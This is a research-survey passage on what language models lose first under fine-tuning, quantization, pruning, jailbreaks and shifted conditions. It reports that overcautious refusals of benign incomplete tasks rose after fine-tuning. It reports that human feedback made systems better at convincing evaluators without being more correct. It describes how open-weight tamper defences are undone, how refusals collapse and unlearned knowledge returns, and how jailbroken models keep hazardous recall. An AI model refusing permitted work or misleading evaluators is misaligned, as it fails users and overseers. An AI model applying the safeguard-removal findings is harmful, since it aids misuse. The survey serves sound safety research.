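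Rosati and colleagues, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use two standard bounds to connect L with the number of training steps. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to a solution. For ordinary gradient descent, the number of steps that suffices to bring the size of the gradient down to ε is

(L × D)² / ε²

Nesterov's accelerated method uses momentum from earlier steps to move faster. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the number of steps that brings it within ε of its minimum is

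√(2 × L × D² / ε) − 1

Suppose D = 1 and ε = 0.01. The accelerated bound gives √400 − 1 = 19 steps when L is 2, and √40,000 − 1 = 199 steps when L is 200. Multiplying L by 100 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about ten, because the bound grows roughly with the square root of L. The bound for ordinary gradient descent grows in proportion to L, so the same change multiplies the number of steps by 100.

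These formulas give upper bounds on the number of steps needed, so a larger L does not prove that every task becomes slower. But no method that uses only gradients can improve on Nesterov's rate in the worst case.

Rosati and colleagues are left with curvature as the defender's way to slow an attacker after rejecting two alternatives: trapping the model in a poor local minimum and moving its weights far from any harmful solution. Poor minima are rare in large networks, hard to find and easy to escape with a noisier training method. Distance is difficult to increase because a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks.

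### Spectral deformation and its limit

A layer's weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and mathematicians call these amounts singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that raising a layer's largest singular value can raise the curvature of the whole loss, provided the neighbouring layers respond to the same directions. Their method, spectral deformation, uses this to make a model hard to train without changing its answers. The developer applies it once, before release:

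1. Choose a few layers of the finished model. Most of the experiments used five, picked at random.
2. Split each layer's weight matrix into its directions and their singular values.
3. Multiply the largest singular values, usually the top 25, by a big number α.
4. Insert an extra layer next to each one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

The stretching and shrinking cancel out, so the model computes what it did before. To see why training becomes harder, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 2, and that weight is replaced by two weights, 2,000 and 0.001. Their product is still 2, but a small change to the 0.001 now has 2,000 times the effect. With a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the curvature in that direction rises from 1 to 2,000², or four million, and the highest stable learning rate falls from 2 to about 0.0000005. Many language models learn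 nothing at rates below one in a million, because the updates are too small to have any effect.

Rosati and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after another technique had suppressed its biological knowledge. With the multiplier α set to 10,000, retraining diverged at all five learning rates they tried, and the model's score on the biology part of WMDP stayed around chance. Before retraining, the model's MMLU score changed by less than one percentage point, even with α at a billion. Smaller multipliers were less reliable, and some made retraining faster.

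Spectral deformation slows all later training, whatever the data. It hinders a company adapting the model for tutoring as much as a stranger teaching it about pathogens, a limitation Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. By itself, the method therefore doesn't determine whether dangerous or benign skills are lost first. The model keeps whatever capabilities it had at release, and an attempt to retrain it is likely to break all of them at once. The method could still help prevent accidents, for instance by stopping harmless fine-tuning from eroding refusals.

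The defence offers much less protection against a determined attacker. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who fully understands it can restore fast training using resources that grow linearly with model size. In a demonstration on a 360-million-parameter model, undoing the defence required about four times as many parameters when α was 100,000, and about ten times as many when α was 10 million. A hundredfold stronger defence therefore required only about two and a half times as many parameters to undo. Under fairly mild assumptions about the network, the proof covers a broad class of methods that slow convergence, but not methods that remove the knowledge itself.

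### Slowing only the harmful task

To create a failure order, a defence has to slow harmful learning without affecting other learning. Some methods try to do this by simulating an attacker's next steps or by coupling the harmful loss to the general loss. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states precisely when this is possible in a simple case.

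Their measure is the condition number κ, the steepest curvature of a loss divided by its flattest. For a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with a suitable fixed learning rate guarantees that

squared distance from the solution after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × squared distance at the start

Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in the squared distance takes about 16 steps when κ is 4 and about 290 when κ is 64.

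Zheng and colleagues consider an attacker who keeps most of a model fixed and trains only a new final layer. The fixed part turns each input into features, the numbers the final layer uses to produce its answer. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three conditions. Its features must make κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, the features must not make κ larger for the benign task, and the model must still perform about as well on the benign task as before.

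Whether such features exist depends on how the two tasks use the data. Suppose the data have two directions, each with a strength equal to the curvature it contributes to the loss. Both tasks start with κ = 4. The developer then multiplies the feature for direction 2 by 4, which multiplies that direction's strength by 16.

| Task | Strengths before (directions 1 and 2) | κ before | Strengths after | κ after |
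|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign task | 4 and 1 | 4 | 4 and 16 | 4 |
| Harmful task with the opposite emphasis | 1 and 4 | 4 | 1 and 64 | 64 |
| Harmful task with the same emphasis | 4 and 1 | 4 | 4 and 16 | 4 |

The change considerably slows a harmful task that relies mainly on direction 2, without harming the benign task. It does not slow a harmful task that uses the two directions exactly as the benign one does. No other choice of linear features would help in that case, because the two tasks would always have the same κ.

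Cases in between are limited too. In the successful example, the harmful task's strengths are one quarter and four times those of the benign task, a 16-fold spread. Changing the features cannot alter that spread, so the harmful κ can be at most 16 times the benign one. Medicine and pathogen engineering share much of their biology, which suggests their spread is small in many directions. This inference comes from the linear case, and nobody has measured the spread for these subjects in a language model.

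Zheng and colleagues tested their method mainly on tasks with no real danger. In a dataset of house sales, they treated predicting the sale price as the harmful task and predicting the plot size as the benign one. The harmful κ rose about 19-fold, while the benign κ fell to about a twentieth of its original value. They also tested two image classifiers, with recognising car models as the harmful task. In a vision transformer, the harmful κ rose about eightfold and accuracy on the original task improved from 81.8% to 82.8%. In ResNet18, an older type of network, the harmful κ rose only 2.4-fold and accuracy on the original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%.

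Selective slowing is therefore possible for some pairs of tasks. But it only slows the attacker, so Rosati and colleagues' limit also applies to selective methods that work by controlling curvature.

### How related, harmless training revives knowledge

Shared features cause a second problem in models that have already unlearned something. Earlier experiments found that a small amount of harmless, loosely related text could bring back what unlearning had suppressed. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a possible explanation.

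They define an alignment score S, the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. For an unlearned model, an acceptable answer is one that does not reveal the removed knowledge. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single word, one small training step changes the score by approximately

η × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

where η is the learning rate. The driving force comes from the new training data and the rebound force from the model's existing habits. The calculation also uses a kernel, a table of how strongly training on one text changes the model's predictions on another.

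To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a training step on a virology textbook raises the model's internal score for an answer containing the removed facts by 0.5 and for an answer without them by 0.1. The driving force is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which pushes S down even though the textbook contains none of the removed facts. Unlearning made answers with those facts unlikely, but it may have left their probabilities relative to one another unchanged. If so, anything that makes these answers more likely as a group also brings back their content.

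The account covers unlearning methods that directly change the probabilities of words, but not those that alter a model's internal representations, such as the procedure Li and colleagues applied to Zephyr-7B. It also covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, because the kernel is unlikely to stay stable throughout pretraining. Models usually learn hazardous biology during pretraining, so applying the account to that knowledge, which matters most here, is only a plausible extension.

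Huang and colleagues have better evidence that training leaves hidden traces. They trained models towards one behaviour, reversed the training until the behaviour returned to its original level, and then repeated the first training. Models with a longer first round learned faster in the second, although all of them behaved about the same when the second round began. Traces were also visible in the probabilities. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the original safety data was −1.38 before any safety training and −1.04 after 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal.

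Elasticity, the pull towards pretrained behaviour, is at best a partial explanation for this. The result also means that two models can pass the same test of behaviour but differ in how quickly they would relearn something.

The theory predicts that safety training on narrow data will be easier to reverse. In one test, some models learned to answer every dangerous request with the same sentence, while others learned refusals in ten different styles. Both groups started out equally safe, but the models with narrower training became unsafe faster, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. Training on varied refusals is an easy way for a developer to make this safeguard last longer. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments agree with the theory's predictions but do not show that the proposed mechanism is correct.

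### Which assumptions hold in practice

Local convexity means that the loss is bowl-shaped near the starting weights. This holds exactly for Zheng and colleagues' attacker, who trains a new final layer with a squared-error loss. The loss of a whole language model is not convex, although a short fine-tuning run may stay in a region where the assumption is roughly true. The accelerated bound depends on convexity, so the tenfold slowdown in the example does too. The bound for ordinary gradient descent assumes only smoothness, which Rosati and colleagues consider reasonable for fine-tuning because these networks are mostly built from smooth functions.

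Linear features describe language models poorly. The tests on image classifiers suggest that immunization can survive some non-linearity, but the attacker in those tests trained only the final layer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain every layer, including those that produce the features, and the condition-number guarantee then no longer applies.

Huang and colleagues' assumption of a stable kernel is more realistic for its purpose than the Pareto assumption behind elasticity, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. Earlier work supports a stable kernel for fine-tuning on limited data, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but it is unclear whether the kernel stays stable in the much longer fine-tuning runs of large companies.

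The least realistic assumption is that the attacker will use the optimizer and learning rate the defender expected. Rosati and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning defeated earlier defences once the learning rate was varied, and that optimizers that account for curvature easily undid them. Spectral deformation withstood three such optimizers when α was large enough. Even so, a claim that a defence makes relearning ten times slower holds only for the optimizers and settings tested.

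## Observations of what models lose first when fine-tuned or compressed

When developers fine-tune a language model on harmless data, it often starts answering dangerous requests well before it loses much of its general knowledge. Compression has less consistent effects. Storing the weights less precisely can severely weaken a model's refusals while it still writes fluently, whereas deleting whole layers tends to destroy its ability to do arithmetic first. Nobody designed these orders of loss, and a deliberate design would have to improve on them.

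### Refusals under harmless fine-tuning

The problem became practical when OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that common, harmless training sets weakened models' safeguards, though less than deliberately harmful examples did.

Guo, Chen and colleagues measured refusals and general knowledge on the same models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. Some runs changed all the weights, and others trained only LoRA's small added matrices. The researchers then counted how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a dangerous request.

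| Model and method | Unsafe answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

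When training could change every weight, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to remove most refusals. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. That is fair for Qwen, but Llama lost nearly 14 points on MMLU, almost a third of its margin over random guessing. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored barely better than chance and still gave unsafe answers to 71% of dangerous requests. Another AI model judged which answers were unsafe, and those answers may be inaccurate when the model giving them has lost this much general ability.

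In the LoRA runs, safeguards still went first, but later than usual. After 100 examples, both models gave fewer unsafe answers than before. By 5,000 examples, Llama's refusals had weakened badly, while its MMLU score had dropped only about three points. LoRA also does not protect against harmful data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on ten harmful examples left the small model Gemma-2-2B refusing less than 30% of the time on three safety tests. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals collapsed in the same way.

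Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave little protection. Guo and colleagues trained some copies of Llama on additional refusals until they gave no unsafe answers. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the copy trained on 256 extra refusals gave unsafe answers 85.7% of the time, and the copy trained on 10,000 did so 59.6% of the time.

To test whether refusals are fragile only because models learn them last, the researchers trained models on science questions or news articles and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's science score fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller change than in its refusals. This is a weak control, because Llama could already answer 92.6% of the science questions before the extra training. Qwen's result on the news articles is more informative. Its score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 with training and then fell only to 37.9, so it kept most of what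 it had just learned.

Refusals can also fail late and suddenly. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, another harmless instruction set. At each step they measured how far the weights had moved in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would take them. Most of this movement came early, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the movement had slowed. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* predicts this kind of delayed collapse from the curvature of the loss, but Wang and colleagues did not measure that curvature. A company that tests its model halfway through fine-tuning could therefore find the refusals nearly intact shortly before they fail.

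### CapTrack's wider inventory of losses

Refusals and MMLU cover only a small part of what a model does. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, combined 28 existing tests and sorted the abilities into three groups:

- **What the model can do** if someone prompts it ideally, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- **What it does by default**, including whether it answers at all, how much it covers and how long its answers are.
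- **How reliably it carries out a task**, such as obeying format rules, calling software tools and remembering earlier instructions.

Researchers fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material mixed with general data. They used two methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains a model to imitate sample answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers while staying close to the original model.

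In a comparison with matched data and settings, instruction fine-tuning lowered scores by about 12.7% on average, compared with less than 3% for DPO. These percentages, and those that follow for instruction fine-tuning on legal data, are relative to each model's original score.

| Ability or behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
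| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the main points of an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Attempting tasks with missing information | −17.5% | −54.9% | Little change |

The largest loss was in handling several languages, where Llama's score fell by up to 29.4%. Qwen's score also fell there, though it was stable elsewhere, while Gemma's barely changed. Models best preserved their ability to use information in the prompt, stay faithful to a source and work with long documents. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Applying DPO after instruction fine-tuning recovered some losses, raising Llama's coverage from 14.1% below its original level to 4.8% above it.

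In the last row of the table, fine-tuning made models refuse more. Thede and colleagues took long documents that ended with a question and cut off the question. A good response would point out that something was missing, but the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models increasingly refused to engage. These refusals did not make the models safer, because the requests were not dangerous. A model could refuse more of these tasks while refusing fewer dangerous ones, and a single overall refusal rate would hide both changes.

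DPO is a better counterexample to the rule that safeguards are always lost first. It reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 1.1% in Qwen and 7.1% in Llama, while one of its multilingual losses was about 9%. Gentler training probably explains part of the contrast with Guo and colleagues' results. Their full-weight runs used a learning rate 250 times higher than the DPO runs, although the two methods are too different for that ratio to measure the pressure exactly.

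Relative scores also favour models that start with high scores. A five-point loss is about 6% for a model that scored 80 and 12.5% for one that scored 40. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the families had different, undisclosed training histories.

Small changes in score may come only from the random seed used in training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Thede and colleagues repeated their tests but kept the training seed fixed, so a change as small as Qwen's 1.1% could easily be noise. The Greek models also show that fine-tuning can preserve most general ability. They stayed within a few points of their original scores, although about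 a quarter of their answers did not follow the requested format.

### Why refusals are fragile

The leading explanations concern where a model's refusals are located, both in its answers and in its weights. One proposal is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will probably go on to refuse, so small changes to those words can change the whole response. Guo and colleagues supported this by making models whose safety had been broken begin each answer with a fixed apology, without retraining them. Unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

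Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise dangerous requests but disrupts the last stage, which turns recognition into refusal. When they copied the final layer's activity at the first word of the answer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, this restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Retraining on ten safety examples reversed the damage from 100 harmless ones, and 50 safety examples were enough to reverse the damage from 5,000. A company can use this retraining to restore its safeguards, but it doesn't protect against someone who removes them on purpose.

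Another explanation is that refusal depends on a small share of the model's parameters. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) builds on evidence that disabling a few neurons can seriously weaken refusal. Guo and colleagues also found support for this explanation when they estimated how sensitive answers were to small changes in the weights. The most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of total sensitivity for refusals but only 27% for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity in one part of the final layer rose about elevenfold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

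Evidence from models that process both images and text complicates this account. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified 30 components that seemed critical for refusal. In a model that had lost half its weights, the refusal rate was 32.5% after removing these components and 32.6% after removing random ones. This result is compatible with the earlier account if refusal depends on a few patterns of activity that each involve many components. In that case, protecting a short list of neurons would not preserve refusal.

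How much safety training a model loses also depends on the new training data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that models became easier to manipulate with hostile prompts when their new data resembled their earlier safety data, even if the new data was harmless. In *CapTrack*, training on a general instruction set weakened refusals of unsafe requests more than training on legal material did. The general set may have been closer to the original safety data, but Thede and colleagues did not test this explanation.

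Choosing fine-tuning data carefully reduces the damage to safety but does not prevent it. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that one method rated as conflicting least with safety training. Its rate of unsafe answers was still about 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second method was less reliable and did worse than random selection for one version of Llama. Elasticity, the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, may add to these effects.

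### Lower precision and lost refusals

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen. It uses no new training examples, so neither elasticity nor similar data can explain why a quantized model stops refusing some requests.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of the 45 compressed versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by between 11 and 68 percentage points, while text quality improved or fell by no more than about two points. The largest drop was in a compressed Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its main quality score rose by 8.5. Formats that kept about five bits or more per weight changed refusal rates by less than three points.

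The quality scores measured coherence and similarity to reference answers, not knowledge. Kadadekar's results therefore show that refusals failed before fluency, but not that they failed before knowledge did. Two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B were exceptions, losing quality and refusals together.

In the compressed models Kadadekar examined, the direction associated with refusal had hardly moved, even where refusals had collapsed. The wording of the refusals was a better warning sign. Models that had lost more refusals tended to open the remaining ones in more varied ways, which is consistent with the safeguard depending on a few stock phrases.

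*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave more harmful answers under quantization or random noise, and the increase was larger at stronger settings. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals and moderate four-bit quantization sometimes preserved trustworthiness. Developers therefore cannot use the number of bits alone to predict the order in which a compressed model will lose capabilities.

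### What goes first when layers are removed

Pruning deletes parts of a network and can damage a model's skills before its safeguards. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four small models, enough to cause damage but not so much that nothing was left to measure. The table shows the share of each original score that remained, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. A model earns a higher refusal score both by refusing unsafe requests and by answering harmless ones.

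| Model | Layers removed | Calling software tools | Mathematics | General knowledge | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0% | 7% | −5% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 37% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5% | 6% | 68% | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4% | 2% | 9% | 64% |

Tool use and mathematics collapsed in every model, while part of the refusal score survived. General knowledge also fell further than refusal in three of the four models, but the comparisons for Llama and OLMo are unreliable. These two began only 7 and 11 points above chance on the knowledge test, so a small change could erase most of their margin. If the scores had not been corrected for guessing, general knowledge would have looked robust in all four models.

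Pruning still badly damaged the surviving safeguards. The models' refusal rates for unsafe requests fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. Dhoka and colleagues detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, so an incoherent reply would count as a failure to refuse. They did not check whether the replies without those phrases were harmful, and models that could no longer do simple mathematics may have offered little real help.

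The contrast between pruning and quantization extends to reasoning. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that eight-bit quantization preserves almost all reasoning ability and four-bit quantization reduces it more, while aggressive pruning makes performance collapse. Compression therefore has no single default order in which models lose capabilities, and a safety test on a quantized model is weak evidence about a pruned one.

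Retraining restores some abilities more fully than others. After brief retraining on a mixture that included refusals, the four pruned models recovered to 96% to 104% of their original refusal scores but only 15% to 38% of their original mathematics scores. This result depended on the training data. When an automated planner left safety examples out of Qwen's retraining, the model refused only 50% of unsafe requests, compared with 97% before pruning.

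### The missing measurement of hazardous knowledge

Researchers have rarely tracked hazardous knowledge separately when they fine-tune or compress a model. Guo, Kadadekar, Dhoka and their colleagues all measured refusals, but none reported scores on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examined both pruning and quantization, and also measured safety by how often models complied with harmful instructions. These studies don't show whether a model loses knowledge of pathogen engineering before knowledge of medicine, after it or at the same time.

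The measurement looks feasible, because a test can measure a model's knowledge even when the model would refuse to share it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) put WMDP questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with and without answer options. The models almost never refused when given options, even on questions they usually refused without them. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same whether or not they refused the open version. Researchers could run the multiple-choice test before and after compression and record refusals separately.

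Quantization can undo unlearning. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment in which quantization brought back up to 83% of the sensitive information that unlearning had suppressed. One plausible reason is that unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased the changes. A developer who removes dangerous knowledge would need to test the compressed versions as well as the original.

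Observations of ordinary models show which capabilities they lose first by default under a particular kind of pressure, but not whether a developer can change that order. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) goes a small step further by choosing which weights to remove based on their role in unsafe behaviour. The refusal rate on one test rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, while the model's language ability appeared intact. Pruning can therefore strengthen a safeguard that it would normally damage. Making a model lose dangerous knowledge before useful knowledge is harder, because the model must lose a capability, not just refuse to use it.

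## Observations of what models lose first on unfamiliar, hostile or overlong inputs

A model's behaviour can break down in an unfamiliar situation, under a hostile prompt or during a very long task, even though its weights don't change. In unfamiliar surroundings, some agents still act skilfully but no longer pursue their intended goal. Hostile prompts that get past a model's refusals tend to damage its reasoning more than its recall of facts. Long inputs make agents unreliable at nearly everything, and can make them refuse more often or less often.

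### Game-playing agents that kept their skill and missed the target

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations in 2022. They used simple video games and reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

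In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The game keeps generating new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

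The researchers made the wall passable to test whether the agents were trying to move right or to reach the wall. Agents that reached it kept moving right in all 114 trials. But the component that estimates future reward gave its highest value to standing at the wall, so a single agent had learned two different wrong targets.

An agent that misses the coin might simply be confused, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Their definition compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward and

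probability of the path if the agent pursues some goal > probability of the path if it follows an arbitrary rule

In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for an agent that reliably walked to the wrong square and about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels largely fixed the problem by making agents go for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could later find them anywhere. Both fixes depend on knowing which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduces that dependence by concentrating training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.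 The paper treats these cases as examples of Christiano's malign failures.

A theorem by Richens and Everitt suggests why an agent can keep its skills after losing its goal. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains, an agent that performs well across many versions of an environment must have learned how that environment works. Varied training therefore forces an agent's skills to be general, but the theorem takes the agent's goal as given, and two different goals may produce identical behaviour throughout training.

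### Wrong goals in language models

The evidence from language models is thinner. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a test of Gopher, an early DeepMind model that had learned to ask for missing values before working out an arithmetic expression. Gopher still asked a redundant question when no values were missing, which is the same kind of failure as in CoinRun but nearly harmless.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links goal misgeneralization to the more worrying finding that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, lost capability explained only a small part of this kind of change, so skill again outlasted good behaviour. The comparison with CoinRun is loose, though, because these models learned from bad examples, whereas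 the CoinRun agents' reward was correct.

A flawed reward can produce similar behaviour. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification and cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. Outsiders often struggle to tell which explanation applies when a deployed language model pursues the wrong target, because they rarely know exactly what its training rewarded.

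### How researchers measure the jailbreak tax

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and the jailbreak tax is the capability the model loses when one succeeds. This loss is hard to measure on dangerous requests, because few people have the expertise to judge weapon instructions and researchers seldom have a version of the model without safeguards for comparison.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers:

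1. They measured a model's normal accuracy on 1,000 biology questions from WMDP and 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems.
2. They made the model refuse the whole subject, either by instructing it to or by fine-tuning it on refusals.
3. They applied eight published attacks and marked the answers that got through.

The tax is then

(normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under attack counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not lower it. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. When it was instructed to refuse them, the highest tax (the proportional drop in accuracy) was 91%, which would leave it solving about 8% of those it answered.

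The largest loss of accuracy in any test was 92%, but some attacks caused almost none. One simple baseline attack got past the instruction to refuse without reducing accuracy, which shows that the refusals had left the model's capability intact and that the other attacks caused the losses. How often an attack succeeded was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy.

Claude 3.5 Haiku needed no extra safety training to refuse mathematics problems that the researchers had reworded to mention bombs and other alarming subjects. To check that the odd wording itself was not causing errors, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in this harmless form. Attacks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

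Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found no sign that larger models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. Harder problems did not consistently lead to larger losses either, and the two most damaging attacks reduced accuracy most on grade-school mathematics.

### Stronger models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The researchers, all at Anthropic, ran 28 attacks on five Claude models and scored the models on five tests of biology and general science. Most of the attacks came from experienced testers who had targeted deployed systems. For each attack, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the model to work through a question and kept the best score, since a real attacker would do the same.

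Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. The table compares these two and gives the average loss over all models, counting Opus 4.6 both with and without extended reasoning. "Gain from reasoning" is the number of points models normally gain by working through a question instead of answering at once.

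| Test | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5, normal → attacked | Opus 4.6 (maximum reasoning), normal → attacked | Average relative loss, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 12% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 7 | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 12% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 7 | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 19% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 17 | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
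| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 25 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 22% |

CloningScenarios accounts for most of what Opus 4.6 lost. Its average loss on the other four tests was only about 3.5%.

Attacks generally reduced accuracy more on tests that demand more reasoning. Across all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% of its normal level on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on WMDP biology, which mainly tests recall. Measured as a share of the margin over guessing, which would score 25% on both tests, the losses are about 33% and 17%. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that five tests are too few to establish a rule. Reasoning helps about equally on ProtocolQA and the virology test, but their losses differ considerably.

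The two studies may disagree about stronger models because their methods differed. They used mostly different attacks, and Zhu and colleagues' ten ways of asking gave an advantage to stronger models, which could make better use of elaborate instructions. Zhu and colleagues also tested much more capable models, so their finding is the better guide to recent systems. However, it covers only one company's models, and most of the 28 attacks would not get past that company's current filters.

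The most effective attack is more worrying than the average one because it reduced accuracy by less than 5% on the three models that Anthropic protects with separate filters, while evading those filters in 92% to 100% of tests. Making it better at evasion did not reduce accuracy further. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

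### Hazardous facts may outlast useful reasoning

A model under a jailbreak attack loses its refusals first, then some of its reasoning, and its recall of facts last. Refusals come first partly by definition, since the capability lost to a jailbreak can be measured only once the attack gets past them. This order is bad for preventing misuse, because a jailbroken model could still recite hazardous facts about pathogens after it had become worse at helping a doctor work through a difficult case.

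But the attacker also needs reasoning to use those facts. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out open-ended biology research as an agent. Nine attacks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with individual losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The ordinary model without extended reasoning had lost about 11% on the five question-and-answer tests. They warn that an attacker who adapted the attacks properly to agents might preserve more capability.

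These results distinguish reasoning from recall, but not dangerous abilities from useful ones. GPQA Diamond tests mostly harmless reasoning and WMDP tests recall close to hazardous subjects, so the benchmarks differ in both the ability tested and the hazard. A fairer test would compare hazardous and harmless problems that need equal amounts of reasoning. Some researchers try to make the loss selective with designs that disrupt harmful outputs, but the ordinary jailbreak tax shows no sign of being selective.

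### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Length can damage a model's work even when nobody is attacking it. Hägele and colleagues asked whether models that fail on long problems make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

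error-incoherence = total variance / total error

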